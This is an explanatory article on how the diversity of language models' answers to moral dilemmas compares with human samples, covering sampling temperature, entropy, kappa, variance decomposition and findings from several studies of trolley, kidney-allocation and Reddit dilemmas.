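# Lower diversity of moral answers from language models than from people

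## How a model's answers are compared with a human sample

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. Researchers have compared models' answers to moral questions with people's answers, and the models' answers usually vary much less. The size of the difference depends on which model answers are compared with which human answers, and published studies differ in this even when they describe their comparisons in the same terms.

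A researcher might ask 100 people whether it is acceptable to lie to a dying relative to spare them distress, then ask one model the same question 100 times in the same words. Asking the model many times is called repeated sampling, and each time is a separate conversation so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. The spread of a set of answers is how much they vary, whatever their average. If 70 people say yes and 30 say no, while the model says yes 98 times and no twice, the people's answers have a much larger spread than the model's.

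### How a model draws an answer

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model answers only yes or no, one random pick determines the answer. When it writes out its reasons first, each token of the reasoning is also picked this way, so two runs can diverge early and reach different verdicts.

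The researcher can adjust the conversion from scores to probabilities through a setting called temperature. For a token with score zᵢ and a temperature T, the probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Mathematicians call this the softmax function. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, describe its two limits: as T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring token, and as T grows without bound, every token becomes equally likely.

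In the example, the odds of yes against no are 49 to 1. If those are the odds at temperature 1 and the model can choose only those two tokens, doubling the temperature reduces the odds to their square root, 7 to 1, or 87.5% yes. Halving the temperature squares them, to 2,401 to 1. Changing the temperature never changes which answer is more likely. Matching the human split of 70/30 would take a temperature of about 4.6, at which a real model would also pick many tokens that don't answer the question.

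Identical answers at a temperature near zero are uninformative, since almost any set of probabilities would produce them. A high temperature also adds little variety when a model strongly favors one answer, because odds of a million to one at temperature 1 are still a thousand to one at temperature 2. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) reports an example in Llama 3.3 70B, whose ratings of simple sentences stayed highly stable from temperature 0 to 2. Brousse and Radpour note that temperature can only add randomness to the distribution the model already has.

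That distribution comes from training. Developers first train a model only to predict text, which produces a base model. Given a question, a base model continues the document in any way that its training text makes likely, which might be with an answer or another question. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through imitation of example answers, learning from preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for outputs that score well. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as steering the base model's broad mixture of characters towards a single assistant character. Narrowing is a fall in the spread of answers, relative either to people or to an earlier version of the same model. The two comparisons need separate measurements, because a base model may already vary less than people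 do.

### Measures of spread and agreement

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of yeses. The people's variance is therefore 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the model's is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. The largest possible variance is 0.25, when answers are evenly split.

Variance can be calculated only for numerical answers, but entropy works for any set of options, including ones with no natural order, such as five different courses of action. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the options, where p is each option's share of the answers. It is measured in bits and shows how uncertain the next answer is. An even split between two options gives 1 bit, and unanimity gives 0. The people in the example score 0.88 bits and the model 0.14. A cruder measure, the consensus level, is the share of people who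 give the most common answer, here 70%.

Total variation distance compares two sets of answers by taking the absolute difference in each answer's share, adding these differences, and halving the sum. Here that is half of (|0.70 − 0.98| + |0.30 − 0.02|), or 0.28, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Studies of spread often report this distance, but it does not measure spread. A second group of people who split 30/70 would have the same variance and entropy as the first, but the distance between the two groups would be 0.40. A large distance can thus come from a shift in opinion, a narrower range of opinions, or both.

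Some moral and legal questions call for a number, and a few extreme answers can then inflate the variance. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked people and models for quantities such as the reasonable number of hours' notice before a landlord enters a flat. They reported the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the answers from the median answer and is less sensitive to extreme answers. For answers of 12, 24, 24, 48 and 72 hours, the median is 24, the distances from it are 12, 0, 0, 24 and 48, and the median distance is 12. However, the measure is zero whenever more than half the answers are the same. For the tolerable number of data breaches per year, it was zero for both people and models, although a different test in the paper detected a difference in spread.

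With a group of raters and a list of questions, one can also ask how often the raters agree. Raw agreement flatters them, since two raters who answer at random will coincide some of the time. Chance-corrected coefficients have the form

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a case in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 0.85. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so chance alone would yield 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. The result, Cohen's kappa, is 0.69.

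Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two by averaging agreement over all pairs and using the pooled answers to calculate the agreement expected by chance. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) note in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing answers and ordered or numerical scales.

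All the agreement coefficients can mislead when one answer dominates. Suppose two models each answer yes to 95 of 100 dilemmas and agree on 92 of them. Chance agreement is already 0.905, so kappa is only 0.16. Geijer and colleagues call this the kappa paradox. The coefficients are also of little use on a single question, where observed and chance agreement nearly coincide. Fleiss' kappa is close to zero both for people who split 70/30 and for a model that splits 98/2. A low kappa is therefore not evidence that answers vary widely, and readers also need the raw answer shares to interpret it.

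### Variation within and between people

A human sample takes one answer from each of many people, while repeated sampling takes many answers from one system. Medical researchers routinely distinguish the corresponding designs. Vanbelle and colleagues, for example, separate studies in which one observer assesses the same patients several times from studies in which different observers each assess them once. Comparisons of models with people often compare a result from one design with a result from the other.

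The law of total variance shows what is at stake. If Y is an answer and X is the person who gives it, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])

The first term on the right is the variance within each person, averaged over people. The second is the variance between people's own average answers. If 70 of the 100 people would always say yes and the other 30 would always say no, the within-person term is zero because nobody's answer varies. The between-person term is 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21, which is the whole variance. If instead each of the 100 people says yes with probability 0.7 on any occasion, the total is again 0.21, but all of it is within persons.

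| Who answers | Variance within | Variance between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 people who always say yes, 30 who always say no | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 100 people who each say yes 70% of the time | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| One consistent person, asked 100 times | 0 | none possible | 0 |
| One model, 98 yeses in 100 runs | 0.02 | none possible | 0.02 |

The first two populations look the same in a single survey. If the same question were asked again, nobody in the first population would change sides, but about 42% of the second would.

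People are only partly consistent when they answer the same question again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save five, then repeated them six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over at least three sessions which of two patients should receive a kidney. When shown the same pair again, participants changed their choice about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used a broader survey that put the same questions to about 2,000 people twice. They attributed 61.2% of the variance around each question's average to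 stable differences between people and 38.8% to noise.

Most human disagreement in that survey was lasting disagreement between people, but a sizeable part came from people changing their answers from one occasion to the next. This within-person variation is the closest human counterpart to sampling a model repeatedly. A person who departs from their usual answer one time in ten has a within-person variance of 0.09. That is more than four times the example model's 0.02, but much closer to it than 0.21 is. The comparison is still rough, because people tire, misread and sometimes reconsider between sessions, whereas a model that starts each conversation afresh varies only through the random draw of tokens.

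### Four comparisons

The simplest design asks one model the same question many times and compares its answers. The answers are often repetitive, which *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) calls intra-model repetition. In an early example, Park and colleagues ran a version of GPT-3.5 about 1,000 times per study and found almost no variation on some questions. More runs give a more precise estimate of the model's probabilities, but they do not add respondents. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) likens the procedure to asking the same person several times, and Brousse and Radpour regard the variation between runs as noise around one fixed judgment.

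That reading does not fit every model as well as it fits the one they tested. A single system can mathematically have a 70/30 distribution of its own, and Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a base model draws on many characters, so separate runs may resemble separate speakers. The human figure of 0.21 is then a reasonable target for repeated sampling if the model is meant to represent a population, but not if it is meant to act as a single consistent adviser.

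Researchers can instead compare several models with each other. One answer from each of 25 models has the same form as a human sample, but the sample is small and the models have learned from overlapping text. Many studies also sample each model repeatedly. Patel and colleagues put each question to 26 models 20 times at temperature 1 and pooled the results, giving up to 520 answers per question. When the question was how many days the government may detain an immigrant before removal, the median absolute deviation was 60 days for the pooled model answers and 8 days for people's answers, the reverse of the usual pattern. The pooled figure alone doesn't show whether the models disagreed with one another or each model gave varying answers across repeats.

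In a third design, one model answers as many different people. To create each simulated respondent, the researcher writes a description, such as an age, a sex and a party, and tells the model to answer as that person. Emulation combines many of these individual answers into a distribution for a population. Estimation asks the model directly what share of a population would give each answer. In emulation, the descriptions supply variation between respondents, but real people who share a description also differ from one another, and repeated runs of the same description reproduce little of that variation. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, estimate that the variation between such runs is 12% of the variation among real people that a description leaves unexplained.

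Finally, a study may compare only the model's average answer with the human average, which is the most common check. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that used models in place of people and found that 35 compared only averages, while 11 looked at the distribution of answers and 6 at individual respondents. On a seven-point scale, a group in which everyone picks 4 has the same mean as a group split evenly between 1 and 7, but the variances are 0 and 9. For a single yes/no question, the average determines the total variance, but an average over several questions does not. If people split evenly on two questions, and a model always answers yes to one and no to the other, both average 50% yes, but the model's answers don't vary on either question.

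Even if a model matched both the average and the spread of human answers, that would not show that it can predict any particular person's answers. Ahn and colleagues point out that randomly shuffling a model's predictions for a question among the participants would leave the average and spread unchanged, while assigning the predictions to the wrong people.

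## One model asked the same moral question many times

An early demonstration of narrow answers came from Park and colleagues, who were testing whether a language model could stand in for the participants in psychology experiments. They took their questions from Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated 28 published studies with large samples of people. Half of these didn't suit a text-only model, for example because they used pictures. The researchers ran each of the other 14 about 1,000 times at temperature 1 on OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that newer models replaced long ago.

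In six of the 14 studies, the model answered at least one central question the same way in nearly every run, which made the planned analysis impossible. Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered matters of opinion as uniformly as if they had a correct answer. They applied the term when at least 99% of runs agreed, a cutoff they acknowledged was arbitrary. In the remaining eight studies, the model reproduced three of the original findings, while the people in Many Labs 2 reproduced four. The model's effects were sometimes far larger than those found in people.

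The temperature setting does not explain the uniformity. At the same temperature, the model gave varied answers to an open question about long-term goals, including becoming fluent in Spanish and working as a freelance software developer.

### Three moral questions

One of the six studies used two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the second, someone saves the five by pushing a large man into the trolley's path. The model answered in all 1,030 runs that pushing the man was impermissible, whereas 17% of the 6,842 people in Many Labs 2 thought it permissible. However, the model's answers about diverting the trolley split 36% to 64%. Their variance was 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.25, compared with zero for pushing the man. How much the model's answers vary therefore depends on the question.

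Another study used a story about a company chairman whose decision has a side effect, which is harmful in one version and helpful in the other. People tended to blame him for the harm but gave him little credit for the benefit. The model gave him the highest level of blame in all 520 runs of the harmful version and the highest level of praise in 99.2% of 520 runs of the helpful version. Hardly any of the people gave him the highest level of praise.

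The third example concerns moral foundations theory, which explains political disagreement by how much weight people give to concerns such as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Participants first place themselves on a seven-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, then rate how relevant each concern is to right and wrong. The model chose "strongly conservative" in 1,026 of 1,030 runs and the middle of the scale in the other four. The researchers could not compare liberals with conservatives because the sample had no liberals.

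They then put the uniform questions again with the answer options in reverse order. The table shows six of the nine questions.

| Answer | People in Many Labs 2 | Model, original order | Model, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man is permissible | 17% | 0% | under 1% |
| The chairman deserves "a lot of blame" | 49% | 100% | 94% |
| The chairman deserves "a lot of praise" | under 3% | 99% | 4% |
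| Respondent is conservative | 23% | over 99% | 0% |
| Respondent would sign a release to appear in a commercial | 54% | over 99% | 92% |
| Respondent prefers a 1% chance of a film star's kiss to a 1% chance of $50 | 47% | 100% | 54% |

When the order of the options changed, at least 90% of runs still gave the same answer to six of the nine questions. But the political answer flipped, with 99.3% of runs now choosing "strongly liberal". In both orders, the model nearly always picked the last of the seven options. The answer about pushing the man held under the new order and also under different personas. All 982 runs that began with a random demographic description still answered that pushing him was impermissible.

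The ratings of moral concerns changed much less than the political label did. The average relevance of authority was 3.34 in the "conservative" runs and 3.36 in the "liberal" runs, compared with 2.81 among human conservatives and 1.88 among human liberals. A researcher who had used only one order would have found an apparently firm political identity, which would have looked even firmer after a thousand more runs in that order.

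### How uniform answers can depend on wording

A simple model from Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows how near-unanimity and sensitivity to wording can go together. Let θ be a language model's underlying position on a proposed action, from −1 (against) to 1 (for). Let m be the strength of the push that some feature of the wording gives, and let s be the width of the zone in which the answers shift from mostly no to mostly yes. The probability that the model endorses the action is

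p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / s))

with a plus sign if the wording favors the action and a minus sign if it works against it.

Suppose the position is almost neutral, θ = 0.05, and the push is m = 0.3. With s = 0.5, the model endorses the action in 67% of runs under one wording and 38% under the other. With s = 0.05, it does so in 99.9% and 0.7% of runs. A small s turns a slight lean into near-unanimity, in whichever direction the wording pushes. If θ were 0.8, the model with the small s would endorse the action almost every time under both wordings. Repeated sampling under a single wording cannot distinguish this settled position from the almost neutral one.

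Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas, using 1.35 million separate requests at temperature 1. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed the same action, with "yes" printed first or second. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, had the largest discrepancy between the two wordings. With "yes" printed first, it endorsed the action 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it required a "yes" than when it required a "no". It must therefore have answered "no" at least 91% of the time, on average, to both kinds of question, so its answers were highly uniform but contradicted each other.

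Some newer models pass this check but fail a subtler one. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, showed almost no difference between the approve and oppose questions. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant what. The model still favored whichever option affirmed the question, with a bias of 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias of this sort.

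The labels on the options can also affect a model's answer. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave models dilemmas that a self-driving car might face, such as whether to hit pedestrians or sacrifice the car's occupants. According to the Royal Society's news release on the study, *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, changing the labels from "Case 1" to "(A)" was enough to influence the choice.

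The same fragility appears in less artificial cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models assigned blame using five verdicts, including one that nobody was at fault. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 96.1% of the posts, and DeepSeek V3, the least consistent model, did so for 86.6%. The temperature was 0.4, which makes models look more consistent than they would at 1. For a verdict chosen in one step, odds of 4 to 1 at temperature 1 become 32 to 1 at 0.4.

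Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking the same question again. Retelling the same events from another point of view altered 24.3%. Asking for the explanation before the verdict altered 22.8%, and moving the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message in which developers tell a model how to behave, altered 22.5%. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when asked the same question repeatedly, but moving the instructions into the system prompt altered 39% of its verdicts.

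The figures for changes to the instructions probably overstate the effect on a typical post, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva selected the 100 posts so that four verdicts were equally common, which gave extra weight to close cases. GPT-4.1's 39% is still ten times its 3.9% rate of disagreement with itself. Changing the instructions also affected four models designed to reason at length, which changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

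Wording can also change how much the answers vary. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, gave GPT-4o the trolley problem 100 times in each of four wordings. When the prompt named the problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", 14% of the answers were yes, 17% were no, 48% took no clear position and 21% were refusals. The entropy of that distribution is 1.8 bits, out of a maximum of 2 for four categories. When the prompt asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, 99% of the answers were yes.

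Most of the variety in the first set of responses is between answering the question and avoiding it, rather than between opposing moral views as in a divided population. Himmelreich attributes the refusals to safety training that responds to requests for advice, not to a moral objection to pulling the lever. GPT-4o never answered yes to the version with the large man, however the question was worded.

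GPT-4o's share of yes answers to the original trolley prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, although the model version and the prompt were the same. The rates were stable within each session, so more runs on either day would not have revealed the change. Himmelreich suspects that the cause was a change in OpenAI's safety filters, which operate outside the model.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' explanations on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Across six dilemmas and three prompt styles, the standard deviation of each model's scores stayed below the human baseline of about 0.75. So a model may change its verdict when the prompt changes but still give the same kind of justification.

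### Pooling answers across wordings

If a model always answers yes to one wording of a question and no to another, a researcher who pools the answers gets a mix of yes and no. The total variance includes variance within each wording and variance between wordings, just as a human sample includes variance within and between people. Pooling adds the variance between wordings, but the amount depends on which wordings the researcher includes.

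The reasoning model o3 answered yes to Himmelreich's four wordings of the large-man dilemma 5%, 6%, 43% and 9% of the time. The average is 16%, close to the 17% of people in Many Labs 2 who found pushing the man permissible. Without the 43%, which came from the wording that describes the scenario in full, the average drops to 7%. Many of the answers other than yes were refusals, so even the match at 16% reflects little moral disagreement.

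Pooling the answers to both orders of the political question from Park and colleagues gives a sample that is half strongly liberal and half strongly conservative, with fewer than 1% in the middle, compared with 39% of people in Many Labs 2. When answers are grouped as liberal, moderate or conservative, pooling cuts the total variation distance to the human sample from 0.77 for the original order to 0.39. The pooled sample is still polarized in a way the human sample isn't. On the question about pushing the large man, pooling adds almost no diversity, because the model gave the same answer in both orders.

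The variation between wordings is partly systematic. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that rewording changed verdicts most on the posts where a model's repeated verdicts also varied most. Edits to the posts changed 54% of the verdicts that nobody was at fault, but only 8.9% of those that blamed the other party. Sensitivity to wording therefore partly indicates which cases are close for a model, though these may not be the cases that divide people.

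People disagree even when they all read the same question, so varying a model's answers by changing the question does not reproduce that kind of disagreement. Balanced wordings are better suited to finding a model's central position, because their effects cancel out. Huang used them this way and found fairly stable positions. On a scale from −1 to 1, numerical ratings of the same dilemma differed by only 0.10 to 0.21 across logically equivalent formats, and they agreed well with decisions the models wrote in their own words.

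### Kidney patients and coin flips

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with participants in earlier studies of organ allocation. Each question described two patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. In the main experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model went through the full series of 14 pairs 60 times at temperature 1. Within a series, the model could see its earlier answers, as a person filling in a questionnaire could.

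On average across the pairs, 17.31% of people's choices went against the majority. For the eight models listed, the average ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The results for individual pairs indicate that each model's choices were compared with its own usual choice, so the percentages measure how much its answers varied, not how often they matched people's. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, tended to favor patients with fewer dependents, the opposite of the human preference.

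An average over 14 pairs can hide a split on one of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave the same answer on 11 pairs, but it split 48% to 52% between two 32-year-old non-drinkers, one with one dependent and the other with two. Raising the temperature did little to produce such splits elsewhere. At temperature 2, GPT-4o still gave the same answer in all ten runs on 12 of the 14 pairs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's output became gibberish.

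Dickerson and colleagues argue that it is fair to compare many people with one model because a deployed system may face the same kind of decision again and again. It is also reasonable to compare a model with a single person. Keswani and colleagues found that people who saw the same pair of kidney patients twice changed their choice about 6–20% of the time. The published results for each pair imply that two runs of Claude 3.5 Haiku would differ on nearly 10% of pairs, two runs of DeepSeek-R1 on about 6%, and two runs of DeepSeek-V3 on less than 2%. The comparison is rough because the two studies described different patients, but it suggests that the more variable models were about as consistent as one person and the others considerably more consistent.

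A forced choice between two patients gives no way to express indecision, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a third option, flipping a coin. People used this option in most of the scenarios. The models hardly ever did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it more often than the others, stayed well below the human rate. The researchers also tried other ways of expressing indecision, including "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". These affected a few models, but indecision remained rare. At temperature 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose the coin, but much of their output was gibberish, so this is weak evidence that they were undecided.

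Indecision within one judge is different from disagreement between judges. If 100 people are all torn and all choose to flip a coin, their answers don't vary. If 50 are sure that Patient A should get the kidney and 50 are sure that Patient B should, their answers are split as evenly as possible between the two patients, even though nobody is undecided.

A model can give the same answer every time and still be undecided. When the researchers asked each question without showing the earlier ones, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the coin flip for one pair of patients who differed only in their drinking. Similarly, a split in the answers does not show that a model contains two opposing views. Gemini 1.5 Pro's near-even split between two patients might be how an undecided judge answers when no coin flip is available.

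People who choose a coin flip don't always find the considerations evenly balanced. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people may choose it because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome. A model could choose a coin flip as often as people do, but not for this reason or in the same cases.

Dickerson and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tried to train models to hesitate. They gave four open models additional training on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, with the coin as one of the options. None of the models had expressed indecision before the training, and afterwards they did so often. But more than 60% of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they failed to express indecision in more than 75% of the cases where the person was undecided.

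### Newer models

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behavior from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). A nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated the same descriptions. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. For almost all the companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

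Kirgis presents these results as the bias and variance of the models, but the variance is mostly between models and between companies. Each model's score on an item was an average, either of ten separate answers or of the most likely ratings weighted by their probabilities. The study therefore shows that the models' typical ratings differed from people's, but it can't show whether any one model's answers varied less than people's.

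The lack of variety in answers has weakened in some models and remains strong in others. Himmelreich's trolley experiment partly updates the one by Park and colleagues, although the prompts differ. The older model, text-davinci-003, split 36% to 64% on whether diverting the trolley is permissible, while GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o3 answered yes in 97–100% of runs, so the newer models are more uniform on this question. When asked about pushing the large man, the older model always gave the same answer. GPT-4o still never answered yes, but o3-mini did in 53% of runs.

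*CogGym* (2026) compares human and machine cognition and is not specifically about morality. It reports how much of the human variability on each item reappears when a model answers repeatedly at temperature 1. The share was 72% for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. Near-unanimity is therefore no longer typical of every leading model, but all four varied less than people did, including models whose average answers tracked the human averages reasonably well.

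## Contested dilemmas and the range of reasons given

A model that nearly always gives the same answer can match people closely on questions where people agree, but not where they are divided. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) measured how the match between models and people changes as human disagreement grows, and compared the reasons that both gave for their verdicts.

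Russo and colleagues built their Moral Dilemma Dataset from r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum of personal conflicts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them without the forum's style. They kept 1,618 of the rewritten dilemmas, with 51,776 human judgments, or 32 per dilemma on average. Each judgment contains a commenter's verdict on the person who posted and a written reason. They coded the verdicts as "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

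The rewriting was meant to stop models from recognizing posts they had seen in training and from siding with the narrator. On the original posts, models' answers were close to the commenters' when over 90% of commenters backed the narrator, but not when over 90% condemned the narrator. After the rewriting, models matched the commenters about equally well in both cases.

Ten models judged the rewritten dilemmas, including GPT-4o-mini, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Each model judged each dilemma at temperature 1, once for every human judgment of that dilemma. The gap for a dilemma is the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of model runs that answered "acceptable". With only two possible answers, this equals the total variation distance.

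The average gap was 0.23 to 0.25 for the three OpenAI models and 0.29 to 0.34 for the other seven. A panel that pooled answers from different models had the smallest gap, 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user with a particular profile gave a gap of 0.27 or 0.29, depending on how the researchers built the profiles. Models matched people well when at least 90% of people agreed. In the most divided group of dilemmas, where 50% to 60% agreed, the gap was about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.3 for the panel.

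### How much of the gap is arithmetic

Suppose a model always gives the majority answer. If a share c of people give that answer, the gap between the model's share and theirs is 1 − c, which is the share of people in the minority. The gap is 0.05 at 95% consensus and 0.45 at 55%. The model gives the majority answer in both cases, so the gap is nine times as large only because more people dissent. A gap that widens as consensus falls is therefore not evidence that models understand hard cases less well.

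Under the opposite rule, a model answers "acceptable" half the time, regardless of the dilemma. Its gap is c − 0.5, which is smallest where people are most divided.

| Consensus level | Gap if the model always gives the majority answer | Gap if the model always splits evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 65% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
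| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average row applies to this dataset because its 1,618 dilemmas are split into five consensus groups of 323 or 324. Russo and colleagues don't explain why the groups are so even, so the averages are approximate. Even so, the OpenAI models' overall gap of about 0.25 is what either rule would produce. A third rule, always giving whichever verdict is more common across the whole forum regardless of the dilemma, would produce a gap of roughly 0.3, about the same as Llama 3 70B's.

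The gaps at different consensus levels are more informative. In the most divided group, a model would have a gap of about 0.45 if it always gave the majority answer and 0.55 if it always gave the minority answer. The OpenAI models' gap of 0.34 is lower than both, so they must have varied their answers on at least some of these dilemmas. A model that gave the majority answer in 89% of runs, where 55% of people gave it, would have the same gap, and its answers would still vary much less than people's.

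In the other four groups, always giving the majority answer would produce an average gap of 0.20, compared with about 0.23 for the OpenAI models, as estimated from their overall average. The models' gap was smaller than this rule would produce where people were most divided, but slightly larger elsewhere. Low spread alone can't explain the larger gap. The models must sometimes have favored the minority's answer, or split when people were nearly unanimous.

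Results at temperature 0, where answers hardly vary, give a rough idea of how often models sided with the minority. A unanimous model has an average gap of at least 0.25 on these dilemmas, and the ten models averaged between 0.29 and 0.41. When a unanimous model sides with the minority, its gap is c, the share of people in the majority, instead of 1 − c. If it does so in a share m of dilemmas, equally often at every consensus level, its average gap is 0.25 + 0.5m. This gives m as about 8% for o1, 18% for GPT-4o-mini and 32% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The true shares would be higher if the models mostly sided with the minority on dilemmas that divided people almost evenly, where doing so adds little to the gap.

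Pooling several models' answers can also shrink the panel's gap by arithmetic alone. Apart from sampling error, the pooled gap can't exceed the average of the models' separate gaps, which was 0.29 here. It falls below that average when some models say "acceptable" more often than people do and others less often. The panel's gap of 0.22 therefore partly reflects disagreement between models, and it doesn't show that any one model gave more varied answers.

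### The people in the comparison

These calculations use the forum's verdicts as the human standard, but the commenters chose to take part. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) analyzed 369,161 posts from the same forum and noted that 44% of Reddit's users are aged 18 to 29. They also surveyed 510 Americans, chosen to match the census, who reported similar dilemmas in their own lives. The survey is good evidence that the forum's topics are ordinary, but it doesn't show that the wider population would split the same way over them.

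Commenters can also read earlier replies before they write. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, tested how much other people's verdicts influence a person's own judgment. Their 2,159 participants each judged two of 135 dilemmas from the forum, then judged them again. In between, some saw how the forum had split, while a control group only labeled the topic. Participants who saw the split changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of judgments, compared with 5.3% in the control group. Their rate was 27.3% when their verdict was in the minority and 7.9% when it was in the majority.

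If commenters respond in the same way, the forum's verdicts are more uniform than independent judgments would be. The comparison would then understate how much more people's answers vary than the models'. However, commenters see arguments instead of percentages, and dissenters may be more or less inclined to comment, so the net effect is uncertain.

Russo and colleagues kept only 7.2% of the posts. They asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether each rewritten text still resembled the forum's content, and dropped the text if any answer was yes. The remaining dilemmas may be unusual, but a further 300 from the forum gave a similar panel gap of 0.24, so the result doesn't depend on these 1,618.

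A more serious problem is that people judged the original posts while models judged rewritten ones. Russo and colleagues asked 100 people factual questions about one version or the other, and 86–92% of answers about the rewritten texts matched the most common answer about the originals. They did not check whether people reached the same verdicts on both versions.

In one published example, a supervisor files a disciplinary report against her younger sister, a 16-year-old cashier. The retelling doesn't make clear which sister wrote the post, so a model that has to judge "the main actor" could judge the wrong one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changing the point of view can alter models' verdicts, so the rewriting could account for part of the gap.

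The published paper also gives the forum's overall split as 63% of comments against the narrator and 27% in favor. An earlier version by Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reverses these figures. The gaps are the same in both versions. Only the earlier version reports that models usually defaulted to "acceptable" on divided dilemmas.

### The values behind the verdicts

The reasons are a more direct test of variety, because the researchers could measure the spread of each group's reasons separately. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values in their reasons, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. Nine of the ten were the same in both groups. Autonomy was the most common value in both, at 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

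These percentages pool all the dilemmas, so they combine variety between dilemmas with variety among answers to the same dilemma. Russo and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the values for each dilemma, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. This is a better measure of how differently people reason about the same case, and the gap between people and models is much smaller.

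Some of the difference might arise because models' verdicts vary less. If a model nearly always answers "acceptable", it nearly always gives reasons for that side, while a divided group of people gives reasons for both. But this can't explain all of the difference, because people's reasons had higher entropy than models' at every consensus level, including on dilemmas where almost everyone agreed.

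The count also depends on how software identified the values. Russo and colleagues used Kaleido, a model that Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Value Kaleidoscope*. Kaleido was trained on 218,000 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 had generated for 31,000 short situations. Given the situation of lying to protect a friend's feelings, for example, it can produce "honesty" and "friend's well-being".

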